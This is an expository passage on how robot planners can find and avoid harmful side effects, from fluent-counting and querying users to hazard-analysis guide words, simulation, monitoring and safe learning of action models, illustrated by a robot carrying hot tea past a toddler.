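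The count depends on the choice of fluents, so the planner's choice of plan can too. For example, in the tray plan the robot could carry the cup on the tray or first move the cup to the counter. In both versions, it puts the tray on the low table, returns to the kitchen and closes the door.

| Side effects | Carry the cup | Leave the cup |
|---|---|---|
| About the tray | 4 | 4 |
| About the cup | 3: not in the kitchen, in the hall, within reach | 2: not on the tray, on the counter |
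| Total | 7 | 6 |

Minimising changes favours the safer plan, which leaves the cup where it is, by only one change. If the engineer instead records each object's location as a single fluent, rather than one fact per place, moving the cup to the hall counts as one change instead of two, and the tray's move counts only as the goal. Both plans then have five side effects, so the planner may choose either, and the method no longer keeps the tea away from the toddler even though nothing in the house has changed.

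Klassen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to some fluents, such as one for a broken vase. A weight of 100 on reach(C) would determine which plan is chosen in either model. But an engineer who can assign that weight has already identified the danger and could have written a dont-disturb constraint instead. Weights are more useful for comparing moderate inconveniences, where no single change should rule out a plan.

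*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) raises the further problem that minimising changes alone ignores the plan's cost. A robot might walk back through the house to reverse one trivial change. The paper therefore trades off the number of changes against the plan's cost, and argues that small disruptions matter most when a robot performs one task after another in the same place.

### When a change should happen

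Even with perfect weights, a robot that tries to keep everything as it was may resist changes that people want. Klassen and colleagues quote Dario Amodei and his co-authors, who in 2016 called penalising any distance from the initial state a "very naive approach" because the robot would then resist natural changes and other people's actions. Suppose a parent notices the hot tea during the delivery and moves it to a high shelf. A robot that minimises the difference from the initial state has a reason to put the cup back on the tray.

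Klassen and colleagues reply that this hardly matters in classical planning, which assumes that nobody else acts. That assumption holds in the planning problem but fails in a house where a parent and a toddler also act.

Another option is to change the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment (the *stepwise inaction baseline*) and penalises the robot only if acting has worse consequences. The parent's decision to move the tea then counts neither for nor against the robot.

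This comparison requires predicting what people would do if the robot stood still, which is often harder than predicting what the robot would do. Doing nothing also never incurs a penalty, so if a guest leaves hot tea on the low table and the toddler walks towards it, the robot has no reason to intervene. That may be acceptable when the safety claim covers only the effects of the robot's own plan, but such a claim doesn't show that the toddler is safe.

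### Other people's goals and habits

Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is good or bad often depends on the people it affects. Keeping a screwdriver may help a robot but hinder everyone else. They therefore propose measuring what other agents can still do after the robot carries out its plan.

A plan has a *goal side effect* on an agent if the agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. To score a plan π, the engineer lists possible goals g of agents i, gives each a weight w, and adds up the weights of those that the plan blocks:

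score(π) = Σ w(g, i), over every listed goal g that agent i can no longer achieve after π

If each weight is the probability that somebody will pursue that goal next, minimising the score minimises the chance of obstructing that person. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They supplement the robot's own reward with the future returns that others can expect, using weights that range from self-centred to selfless.

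A plan has a *policy side effect* if it stops an agent from achieving a goal in a particular way. A *policy* here is a rule for what action to take in each state, such as a parent's habit of fetching the tea from the kitchen counter. A plan that blocks a goal also blocks every policy for achieving it, but a plan can block one policy and still leave the goal achievable in another way.

In the main example, a robot truck on a grid is trying to reach a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks all three goals, so the plan's goal score is 3 if each goal has a weight of 1.

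The truck can also clean up to three squares. In one plan that includes cleaning, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, so only one goal is blocked. But the raccoon has to take a different route from the one it planned, so two of the animals' three original plans fail and the policy score is 2.

The experiments show that the number of changed facts can be a poor measure of these effects. In the truck example, the ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three goals. Minimising changes reduced the number to 13, but the plan still blocked all three goals. When the planner minimised blocked goals directly, its plan blocked only one. When it minimised blocked policies, only one of the three original plans failed.

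In another problem, with robots painting floor tiles, minimising changes cut the number of changed facts from six to two but raised the number of blocked goals from none to one. Fewer changes therefore don't guarantee fewer blocked goals. Klassen and colleagues tested only a few problems, and they caution that such results depend heavily on the details of each one.

Avoiding side effects also took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. To check other agents' goals, the planner saves a copy of the state at the end of the robot's plan, searches for a way each agent could achieve each goal, and resets the state after each attempt. In the truck example, planning time rose from half a second to 38 seconds.

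In the tray example, suppose that the parent wants to drink the tea and usually takes it from the kitchen counter. After the original plan, the parent can still get the tea by walking to the hall, so the plan has no goal side effect. It does have a policy side effect, because the parent's habit of taking the tea from the counter no longer works. Neither score reflects the danger to the toddler. If we listed "the toddler holds the cup" as one of her goals, the plan would make it achievable for the first time, which is the opposite of a goal side effect. Measuring what people can still do detects obstruction but can miss an injury that the plan makes possible, so dont-disturb constraints are still necessary for physical dangers.

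The scores are more useful for checking a repair. Klassen and colleagues note that a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf where the robot can still use it but shorter agents can't reach it. If the robot puts the tray on the 1.4-metre shelf, the toddler is safe, but a grandparent in a wheelchair may no longer be able to get the tea. The engineer will find this only if the grandparent's goal is on the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot may disrupt unlisted goals more in order to preserve the listed ones. They acknowledge that their method considers only the next goal after the plan, not a sequence of later ones, and doesn't cover people who act at the same time as the robot.

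A plan can also leave people with false beliefs. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title term for a plan's effects on what others know or believe. A parent who thinks the tea is still in the kitchen has no reason to watch the toddler in the hall. An announcement by the robot might prevent an accident without changing any of the 24 ground facts in the tray model.

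### Asking which facts may change

Sometimes the simplest way for a robot to find out whether a change is acceptable is to ask the user. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of the environment into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. The robot treats features in the third group as forbidden until a user permits a change.

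The robot asks only about features that could affect its choice of plan, because asking about every unknown feature would be tedious. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The fastest route dirties the carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the best remaining route moves a box and opens a door. The program keeps forbidding features in this way and recording what the next-best route would change. One box and one door never appear in these routes, so the robot never has to ask about them.

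If the robot can ask about only k features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*. Let c be the set of features that the user would in fact allow it to change, and u(q, c) the value of the best safe plan after the robot asks question q. The regret is the most that the robot could lose by asking q instead of some other question q′:

MR(q) = the largest value of u(q′, c) − u(q, c), over all q′ and c

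The robot doesn't have to estimate how likely the user is to agree. In a simulated six-by-six grid with ten carpets, the program always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and was faster than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was greatest when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only a few. If the robot could close a door behind it by taking one extra step, asking about the carpet was better than asking about leaving the door open.

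This method starts from a safe plan and looks for a better one. The tray robot has no safe plan to start from, because every plan opens the door and either moves the cup or takes it off the tray. A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers this case. In that paper, the robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

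People's answers depend on how the question is worded. A parent asked "May I move the cup to the hall?" may well agree, imagining one adult carrying it to another. The same parent would answer differently if asked "May I put hot tea where your daughter can reach it?", even though the plan is the same. Zhang and colleagues observe that users often lack the foresight to specify every relevant feature and may wrongly assume that the robot has common sense. An engineer should therefore ask about the consequences on the computed list, including indirect ones, as well as the robot's actions.

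Users may also notice a problem only after it has happened. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), propose that a robot learn about unknown side effects from users' feedback, or that people reshape the environment to reduce them. Relying on feedback is more acceptable for minor harms, such as a dirty rug, than for serious ones, such as a scald. In the hall, people could replace the low table with a higher one.

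### Harm that builds up

Dont-disturb constraints, fluent counts and permissions all depend on the states a plan passes through, but some harm depends on what the robot has done before. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Its passengers may tolerate this occasionally but not on every street. Similarly, a robot that blocks a doorway once for ten seconds causes little trouble, but doing so forty times an hour is a nuisance and could be dangerous if someone has to leave quickly.

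If the engineer knows the rule, the model can include a fluent that counts the blockages, and the earlier methods work again. Srivastava and colleagues point out that adding such details can make planning require too much computation, and that often nobody knows the rule in advance. They instead train a *finite state controller*, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of internal nodes as it processes the robot's actions. At the end of a run, the controller classifies the harm as none, mild or severe. The planner then looks for a plan that keeps the predicted frequency of harm below a limit without raising the plan's cost too far above the original's.

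In one test, a robot pushed a box across a room with a rug, and dirtying more than a quarter of the rug counted as severe harm. After training on 75 labelled runs, a controller with eight nodes classified about 91% of new runs correctly. The original plan caused severe harm in about 95% of simulated runs. The new plan caused none when a 20% increase in cost was allowed, but the planner found no solution when the limit was 15%.

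The method needs examples of the harm, so it suits minor harms, such as dirty rugs and splashed pedestrians, better than serious ones, such as burned children. Someone also has to choose which features of each run the controller receives. If those features don't include whether a person was waiting at the door, the controller can't learn that this matters.

Harm can also build up across separate plans. Weld and Etzioni use the state when each new order is given as the reference point, so changes made by earlier plans are not counted. If every delivery pushes a vase two centimetres towards the edge of a table, and the model records only whether the vase is on the table, each plan satisfies every constraint until the one that knocks it off. To catch this, the engineer needs a fluent for the vase's distance from the edge and a reference point that stays fixed from one delivery to the next.

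## Checking for facts and effects the model leaves out

Constraints, weights and counts all depend on what the model contains, so an engineer needs other ways to look for what is missing. For example, the model may lack a fluent for how close a vase is to the edge of a table.

Suppose the cup on the tray is full to the brim, and tea spills onto the hall floor as the robot walks. Four kinds of gap could keep the wet floor off the list of side effects.

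| Gap | In the tray plan | Usual result | When the result differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fluent | the model has no fluent for a wet floor | false "nothing else changes" | never, because nobody can ask about the floor |
| Missing effect | the model has wet(floor), but not the fact that walking can spill tea | false "unchanged" | undecided, if a closure axiom lists walking |
| Unknown initial value | nobody knows how full the cup is | undecided | false "unchanged", if the program treats unknown facts as false |
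| Missing agent | a dog can bump into the robot and spill the tea | false "unchanged" | undecided, if the engineer doesn't assume that only the robot acts |

An unknown initial value is the easiest gap to handle. If the engineer knows that the floor starts dry and that walking with a full cup on the tray wets it, regression shows that whether the plan wets the floor depends only on whether full(C) is true at the start, which someone can check by looking.

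A false "unchanged" entry is worse than an undecided one because nobody has a reason to check it, and the engineer may use it as a premise in other proofs. For example, a proof that the robot can stop before it hits the toddler may assume a braking distance measured on a dry floor.

### A valid proof with a false conclusion

Suppose the engineer adds wet(floor) to the model, and can think of only one way for a floor to get wet:

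¬wet(floor, s) ∧ wet(floor, do(a, s)) → a = mop

The proof that the floor stays dry is short:

1. The floor is dry at the start.
2. If it is wet after step 5, it became wet during some step, and by the closure axiom that step was mopping.
3. The five steps are opening a door, picking up a tray, walking twice and putting down the tray. None of these is mopping, so the floor is dry after step 5.

The proof is valid, but the closure axiom is false in this house because walking can wet the floor, as the tea on the hall floor shows.

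A proof checker would accept this proof because every step is valid. Comparing the closure axiom with the effect axioms wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the engineer forgot about spills when writing both. The engineer can find the mistake only by comparing the axioms with the house, and needs some way to decide what to look at there.

### Guide words for the robot

Safety engineers use *hazard analysis* to search for possible sources of harm. One widely used method is HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", which comes from the chemical process industry. Analysts consider what passes across the boundary of a system, such as fluids, forces and signals, and combine its properties with a fixed list of guide words:

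no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before, after

"More" applied to temperature means something is too hot, and "reverse" applied to flow means a fluid runs the wrong way. The analysts drop combinations that make no sense and work out the consequences of the rest.

In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) tried a variant called SHARD on a design for a robot waiter that brings drinks to customers. SHARD was written for computer systems, and its guide words are omission, commission, early, late, coarse (a value that is obviously wrong) and subtle (a value that is wrong but plausible). In six sessions in 2011, the team applied these words to some of the robot's tasks and found, for instance, that a cup could slip out of a weak grip and spill on the floor.

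The guide words worked well for faults inside the robot but did little to make the team think about the robot's surroundings. The team discussed only the outside objects that the robot needed for its job. They often couldn't judge how serious a fault was without knowing what else was in the room. A robot that moves too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that guide words like those of HAZOP and SHARD look complete, which may mislead manufacturers into thinking that their hazard assessment is complete too.

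The study's design assumptions also excluded some hazards before the analysis began. Drinks came in bottles or lidded cups, and the robot carried them in an internal compartment. The team also assumed that no drink was hot enough to need special handling. An engineer who copied these assumptions for the tray would never consider an open cup of hot tea, so the list of assumptions is a good place to look for missing fluents.

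### Guide words for the house

Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that most of what a robot must cope with may be unrelated to its task. They call these unrelated encounters *non-mission interactions*. For example, a waiter robot may have to avoid a guide dog while serving drinks. To find such interactions, they developed Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), whose guide words are about the robot's surroundings.

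| Group | Guide words | Examples from a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | corridors, polished tiles, doors, artificial light |
| Obstacles and simple objects | point, linear, surface, volumetric | lamps, cables and doorsteps, spilt water, chairs |
| Agents | automatic systems, autonomous systems and other robots, animals, humans | cleaning robots, cats, children playing with the robot |

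The groups are based on the idea that everything around a robot is either part of the background or an object, and that an object either acts with a purpose or does not. The robot's sensors detect every object as a point, a line, a surface or a solid. Analysts list what the robot could meet under each guide word. For each item, they record how the robot should interact with it, how the interaction could fail, what would follow and what could prevent it.

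The trials were small. At a workshop in 2011, four people analysed the robot waiter for less than two hours. They noted that the robot could slip on liquid or broken glass, or fall at a doorstep. They needed help from the method's developers and left out the column for details of how an interaction could fail. Another group analysed a search-and-rescue robot and found hazards such as fire and sheer drops, but nobody involved had enough experience of rescue work to judge the results with confidence.

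The longest trial was a master's project on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student's list included water on the floor, spilt beads, trailing cables and things falling off tables. The student compiled it by brainstorming rather than by visiting a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues say brainstorming would not be enough for a commercial product. The trials suggest that people can use ESHA and that it makes them think of things they would otherwise have missed. They don't show what share of the hazards it finds, because nobody had yet carried out a full analysis.

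In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Harper and Caleb-Solly, two researchers from the same laboratory, report generally positive responses from later workshops. Most participants were academic researchers and students, not safety engineers. Harper and Caleb-Solly also acknowledge that the guide words are informal and lack "any objective proof of completeness".

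The guide words classify things by how they appear to a robot's sensors, mainly its cameras. This is a weakness in the tray example because a cup of hot tea has the same shape as a cup of cold tea. An analyst using the shape words would notice the cup but not its heat. "Ambient conditions" includes only the temperature of the surroundings, so someone still has to think of asking what is in the cup.

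### Pairs of objects

The spilled tea might also harm something that neither the robot nor the toddler touches. Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, calls this an *object interaction hazard*, which arises when an object a robot is handling interacts with another object nearby. Ertle wrote that neither research nor the relevant safety standards had addressed such hazards.

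An engineer can look for effects the model leaves out by pairing each object the robot handles with each object near its route. If the robot handles a tray and a cup and passes five other objects, there are ten pairs to consider. Most will be harmless, such as the tray and an umbrella stand, but hot tea from the cup could spill onto an extension lead.

HAZOP starts from how the robot or its load could behave differently from what the designer intended, ESHA starts from what is in the house, and pairing starts from what the robot brings close together. The next table applies a few prompts from each approach to the tray plan, with answers a parent might give while walking through the house.

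| Prompt | Question | Answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP: more | What if there is more tea in the cup than usual? | it spills when the robot walks | unknown initial value of full(C) |
| HAZOP: early | What if the robot lets go of the tray too early? | the tray tips and the cup slides off | missing effect of putting down |
| ESHA: terrain surfaces | What is the hall floor made of? | varnished wood, which is slippery when wet | missing fluent, wet(floor) |
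| ESHA: linear obstacles | Is there anything long and thin on the route? | a raised doorstep, which jolts the tray | missing effect of walking |
| ESHA: animals | Which animals might be there? | a dog that runs to the door when it opens | missing agent |
| Pair: tea and extension lead | What could the tea do to the lead? | run into a socket | missing fluent, wet(socket) |

None of these answers comes from the logic, but the engineer can put them into it. For example, a better closure axiom for the floor would be:

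¬wet(floor, s) ∧ wet(floor, do(a, s)) → a = mop ∨ ¬lid(C, s)

The floor becomes wet only if someone mops it or the cup has no lid. If the cup has no lid, the engineer can no longer prove that the floor stays dry, so the entry becomes undecided. Putting a lid on the cup makes the proof work again.

The new axiom still contains a completeness assumption. If the dog's water bowl is in the doorway and the robot knocks it over, the floor gets wet even though the lid is firmly on the cup. Each repair to the model therefore requires checking the house again.

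### Planning around effects that may happen

Sometimes the engineer knows about a possible effect but can't tell whether it will occur. In 2002, Andrew Garland and Neal Lesh proposed annotating actions with such possible effects and ranking plans by their risks.

For the tray, an engineer could annotate picking up, walking and putting down with "may spill tea if this moves an open cup". The original plan has four steps with this annotation. A plan that first moves the cup from the tray to the kitchen counter has only two, picking up the cup and putting it down, both in the kitchen, so it ranks higher even though nobody has estimated the chance of a spill.

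A simple count gives every possible spill the same weight, so the engineer would do better to count spills near the toddler separately. There are two of these in the original plan and none in the alternative. The ranking also leaves out any effect that nobody has annotated, so it is useful only after a search like the one with guide words.

Some planners deliberately leave out possible outcomes to plan faster. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement next to a street. The robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when moving at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. If the planner ignores sliding and the robot slides, the robot has to work out a new plan while standing in the road.

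Their solution is to include every outcome in states from which the robot is fairly likely to reach a dangerous state, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. They found it more useful to add detail to these earlier states than to the dangerous states themselves, because by then it is too late to avoid them. They report that in three simulated problems, including one about charging electric cars, this significantly reduced replanning in risky states without slowing the planner.

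For the tray, a planner could ignore spills in the kitchen but include them once the robot approaches the hall. In the experiments, "fairly likely" meant a probability of at least 25%, so a planner could ignore a one-in-five chance of spilling hot tea on a toddler. A list of side effects for safety purposes should include such outcomes, even if leaving them out saves the planner a lot of time.

### Learning from side effects after deployment

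A robot's actions may have side effects that nobody suspects until the robot is in use. Saisubramanian and colleagues leave the robot's model of its task unchanged and add a separate function that predicts the penalty for side effects. The robot gets feedback on some of its actions, learns to predict the penalty for the rest, and then makes a new plan.

The task takes priority over avoiding side effects, but the user can allow some *slack*, which is how much worse the robot may perform its task. Let V be the expected cost of the best plan, and V′ the expected cost of the best plan without any action that has a side effect. The least slack that avoids every side effect is then:

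δ = |V − V′|

If pushing a box across a rug takes 20 seconds and pushing it around the rug takes 23, the slack is three seconds. If there is no way around the rug, no amount of slack is enough, and the robot can only reduce the damage.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in simulation with a robot that pushed a box across a 15-by-15 grid and a car that could splash pedestrians. In the box problem, the penalty was 10 on one kind of surface and 5 on another. They compared several kinds of feedback on five layouts of each problem.

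| Feedback | What the robot receives | Result or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | large reduction in side effects after 500 queries, but people may not know exact penalties |
| Strict approval | "yes" or "no" for randomly chosen actions | large reduction after 500 queries, but mild and severe effects look the same |
| Corrections | a better action whenever a person intervenes | needed few samples, but someone has to watch constantly |
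| Demonstrations | examples of a person doing the task | not always effective, because the robot learns nothing about situations that nobody demonstrates |
| Exploration | penalties for actions it tries itself | effective after a reasonable number of runs, but trying actions may be dangerous outside a simulator |

In another test, the robot's description of a state left out the type of surface, which the robot doesn't need to know to push a box. The robot then knew only whether it was pushing the box. Pushing it led to a penalty on the rug but not on the bare floor, so the feedback seemed contradictory, and the robot was worse at avoiding side effects. Feedback can therefore supply a missing effect, but it is much less useful when a fluent, such as the type of surface, is missing.

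People can get around effects missing from a robot's model by changing the room instead of the robot. In one version of the box problem, a simulated person could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase into a corner. After watching at most five of the robot's runs, they could choose a change that avoided the side effects, even though the robot's model still contained nothing about rugs. In the tray example, a parent who noticed tea on the floor could buy a cup with a lid without changing the software.

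The study deliberately excludes effects that are critical to safety. It also assumes that a given action in a given state always has the same side effects, but a cup may spill on one walk and not on the next.

### Looking for broken assumptions in simulation

An engineer can use a simulator to test safely what happens when an assumption fails. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) combines simulation with logical proof. Its example is a controller that should lock a car's doors whenever the car is moving, so that passengers can't fall out, and unlock them whenever it is stationary, so that passengers can escape a fire.

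The proof that the controller works is a chain:

moving ↔ wheels turning ↔ wheel signal ↔ lock signal ↔ doors locked

The controller is responsible for only one link, sending the lock signal if and only if it receives the wheel signal. The other three links are assumptions about the road, the wheel sensors and the locks. If all four links hold, the doors are locked if and only if the car is moving.

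But a car can slide across ice with its wheels locked. The controller then unlocks the doors while the car is moving, because the wheels are not turning. As in the dry floor example, the proof is valid but its conclusion is false.

Innes and colleagues first use logic to check that the requirements and assumptions fit together. They then write down what a failure would look like, such as "the car is moving and the doors are unlocked", and trace it back to the assumptions that would have to be false. Finally, they use CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, to search for conditions that make those assumptions false. CARLA can vary properties such as a car's mass, tyre friction and wheel stiffness. They describe their approach as a proof of concept.

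An engineer could test the assumption that walking doesn't spill the tea in the same way, by varying the tea level, the robot's speed and the doorstep height in simulation. If the cup spills whenever the doorstep is higher than one centimetre, the engineer has found both an effect the model leaves out and the condition that triggers it.

Simulation is useful for finding failures, but a simulation that finds none is only weak evidence that the plan is safe. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that when an event never occurs in a simulation, testers can't tell whether it is rare or whether errors in the simulator are hiding it. For example, a simulator that models tea as a solid block would never show a robot spilling it.

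### Monitoring the plan as it runs

Some gaps show up only when the robot carries out the plan. The proof helps identify what the robot should monitor, because any of its premises about the house could turn out to be false. Before step 3, for example, the robot could check that the cup is on the tray, the lid is on the cup and the doorway is clear.

These checks cover only fluents that are in the model. A more general measurement can reveal a change that no fluent represents. Suppose the robot's arm measures the weight of its load. According to the model, nothing leaves the tray between steps 2 and 5, so the weight should stay the same. If it drops by 30 grams on the way to the hall, nothing in the model explains the drop. The robot can report that something is wrong, though it can't conclude that tea is on the floor.

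Ertle proposes that a robot should also assess the risk of what might happen next, by using its model to predict possible situations and applying stored safety rules to each. He tested this approach in simulations and with a real robot. He wrote the rules in general terms so that they would still apply in situations nobody had foreseen. A rule such as "keep hot liquids away from children" could apply to a child who was not in the original plan, but the robot would still have to recognise the child and know that the tea is hot. Ertle also acknowledges that the safety knowledge may be incomplete.

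The robot also needs a safe way to respond. Stopping is not always safe, since a robot that stops in the doorway blocks it, and one that stops beside the toddler may be holding a leaking cup above her head. Like the robot that has to replan in the street, it may be in a bad place when it discovers the problem. The engineer should therefore decide in advance where the robot can safely stop, and compute the side effects of getting there as for any other plan.

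Monitoring often detects a change only after it has happened. It can't prevent the first drops from reaching the floor, but the robot may be able to warn the parent before anyone slips.

### When to stop looking

An engineer could keep asking questions about the house forever, so they need a reason to stop. Harper and Caleb-Solly take that reason from UK law, which requires people to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A developer can defend overlooking a danger by showing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, that preventing it was not reasonably practicable, or that it was outside the developer's responsibility.

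An effect counts as unforeseeable only if a competent safety engineer would have missed it, regardless of how hard this particular engineer tried. An engineer who overlooked tea on the floor could hardly call it unforeseeable, because Dogramadzi and colleagues listed spilt water as a hazard for robots in 2014.

For the tray plan, it might be reasonable to stop when all of the following are true:

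- Every ESHA guide word has at least one entry, or a reason for having none.
- Someone who lives in the house has walked the route with the engineer.
- A second analyst, working separately, has found nothing new that could cause harm.
- Simulations and supervised trial runs, with no child present and water instead of tea, have produced no change that the model can't explain.

The search should start again if the family gets a dog or the toddler learns to climb.

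Meeting these conditions does not prove that the vocabulary is complete. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that nobody can formally guarantee that an analysis has found every hazard, because the robot's environment and working life have no fixed limits. Guide words can at best cover every category of thing. For example, "animals" covers the dog, but someone still has to remember that there is a dog. Harper and Caleb-Solly hoped to give the categories a more rigorous basis by using an *ontology*, a formal classification of what exists, but none of the general ontologies they reviewed had all the properties they wanted.

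ESHA avoids a gap among its environmental features by including "other features", which covers everything the first four guide words miss but doesn't help identify it. An engineer could similarly add a fluent to the model that means "something not named here has changed". The vocabulary would then cover everything in a sense, but to prove that this fluent stays false, the engineer would need a closure axiom listing every action that could change anything nobody has thought of.

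## Using learned models and language-model planners

So far, an engineer has written every axiom about the tray by hand. Many robots instead learn the effects of their actions from data, and some get their plans from a *large language model*, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next words. A learned model may include effects that no engineer thought of, such as tea spilling whenever the robot crosses the doorstep. It may also omit an effect that matters, with no author who can explain why.

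What an engineer can still prove depends on what the robot learned. The robot may have learned only how its actions affect fluents that people chose, or it may have learned the fluents too. It may instead predict its next camera image without using any fluents.

### Learning effects from demonstrations

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) looked for a way to plan without a model and without ever trying an action that might fail. One of their examples is a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient, where nobody can replan after a failure. The only data are recordings of earlier successful runs, such as those with a person controlling the robot. Each recording contains the complete state before and after every action.

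The learning program begins by assuming that an action has every possible precondition and no effects. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, express the corrections as three rules. For each recorded use of an action:

1. A fact that was false beforehand is not a precondition.
2. A fact that was false afterwards is not an effect.
3. A fact that was false beforehand and true afterwards is an effect.

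Both "the door is open" and "the door is closed" count as facts here. Suppose two recordings show the robot picking up the tray.

| Fact | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is on the counter | true, then false | true, then false | must be true beforehand; becomes false |
| The robot holds T | false, then true | false, then true | must be false beforehand; becomes true |
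| The door is open | true, then true | false, then false | irrelevant and unaffected |
| C is on T | true, then true | true, then true | must be true beforehand; stays true |

The program has learned that picking up the tray does not affect the door. Recording 1 rules out that the action closes the door, and recording 2 rules out that it opens the door. An engineer would otherwise have had to write a frame axiom or a closure axiom to get this result.

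The last row is too strict. The cup was on the tray both times, so the program treats its being there as a precondition, and the robot can't plan to pick up an empty tray. That blocks the repaired plan in which the cup stays in the kitchen. Stern and Juba's example has the same flaw at first. After one recording, a truck may drive from A to B only if a package is waiting at B. A second recording, with the package elsewhere, removes the condition.

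This strictness keeps the predictions correct. Suppose lifting the tray triggers a sensor that switches on the kitchen light, but the light was already on in every recording, so no recording shows the effect. Because "the light is on" was true before every lift, it becomes a learned precondition. The robot will then lift the tray only when the light is already on, so the model correctly predicts that the light will be on afterwards even if it omits the effect.

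Stern and Juba call a learned model *safe* if it never permits an action that the true model forbids, and always predicts the same next state as the true model for the actions it permits:

pre′(a) ⊆ s → pre(a) ⊆ s and result′(a, s) = result(a, s)

Here pre′ and result′ belong to the learned model, and pre and result to the true one. Juba and colleagues prove that their program always produces a safe model, so any plan that works in the learned model also works in the true one. Since both models predict the same states, a list of side effects computed from the learned model is also correct for every fluent in the vocabulary. They add that no other safe model that fits the recordings permits more.

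The model is safe however few recordings there are. More recordings only increase the number of problems that the robot can solve. Stern and Juba prove that the following number is enough:

m ≥ (2 ln d × |A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of fluents, and d is the most values any fluent can take. The formula gives the number of recordings needed so that, with probability 1 − δ, the planner fails on at most a fraction ε of new problems that resemble the recorded ones. For 24 true-or-false facts, 20 specific actions such as "pick up T", and ε and δ both at 5%, it gives about 18,700 recordings, which is too many to ask of a family.

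Far fewer recordings may be enough in practice, especially if the program learns one description of "pick up x" instead of a separate one for each object. Juba and colleagues tested this on twelve standard planning domains, and their program recovered the true model every time from at most two recordings. With a shared description, however, a recording of the robot lifting an empty cup also counts as evidence about lifting a full one, unless the model has a type or a fluent that distinguishes them.

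### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that every action has one definite outcome, that the recordings include the correct value of every fluent, that facts change only through the recorded actions, and that no effect depends on a condition. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games, or for warehouses with reliable sensors, but they can fail in a family kitchen. If the toddler pushes the door shut while the robot is picking up the tray, rule 3 makes closing the door an effect of picking up trays.

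Conditional effects can cause a more dangerous mistake. Suppose that walking spills tea only if the cup is both full and uncovered. In one recording the robot carries a full cup with a lid, and in another a half-full cup without one. The floor stays dry both times. By rule 1, neither the lid nor the half-full cup is a precondition, because each was missing from one recording. The learned model therefore lets the robot walk with a full, uncovered cup and predicts a dry floor. The program applied every rule correctly, and no recording contradicts the result.

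If the effect depends on only one condition, the recordings may reveal that it is conditional. Suppose the cup moves to the hall if it is on the tray and stays in the kitchen if it is on the counter. With one recording of each case, rule 3 implies that "the cup is in the hall" is an effect of walking, and rule 2 implies that it isn't. A program should report this contradiction instead of keeping the result of whichever rule it applied last.

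Several researchers are trying to relax these assumptions. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents a program that learns conditional effects. But it learns by exploring, which Stern and Juba ruled out because an untested action might fail. An engineer could limit the exploration to the supervised trial runs with water instead of tea.

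*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that its method recovers action models well even from recordings in which part of the scene is hidden. For each action and fluent, the evaluation uses the role to which the program assigns the highest probability. One possible role is "not involved", which amounts to a learned frame axiom. Choosing the most probable role gives much weaker assurance than Stern and Juba's guarantee, and an average score doesn't show whether the few mistakes were about door handles or hot tea.

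An engineer can also keep every model that fits the recordings instead of choosing one. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) shows how to compute this set, called a *version space*, and derive two models from it. Plans from the cautious model always work. The optimistic model has a plan whenever the true model does, but its plans may fail. To list side effects, the engineer could mark a fact as undecided if any two models in the set predict different values for it.

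A robot can keep learning while in use. In *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020), a robot that arranges objects on a table compares its predictions with what it observes. If an expected change doesn't happen, it looks for a missing precondition. If an unexpected change happens, it looks for a missing effect by simulating the action from various starting states and training a decision tree on the results.

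The tree uses only facts about objects named in the action, so after a spill during walk(kitchen, doorway), it would leave out how full the cup was. Each learned axiom also loses strength while the robot isn't using it, and the robot eventually deletes it. This is a sensible way to discard mistaken rules about stacking blocks, but the robot could also delete an axiom about a rare accident because it seldom uses it.

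### Learning the fluents as well

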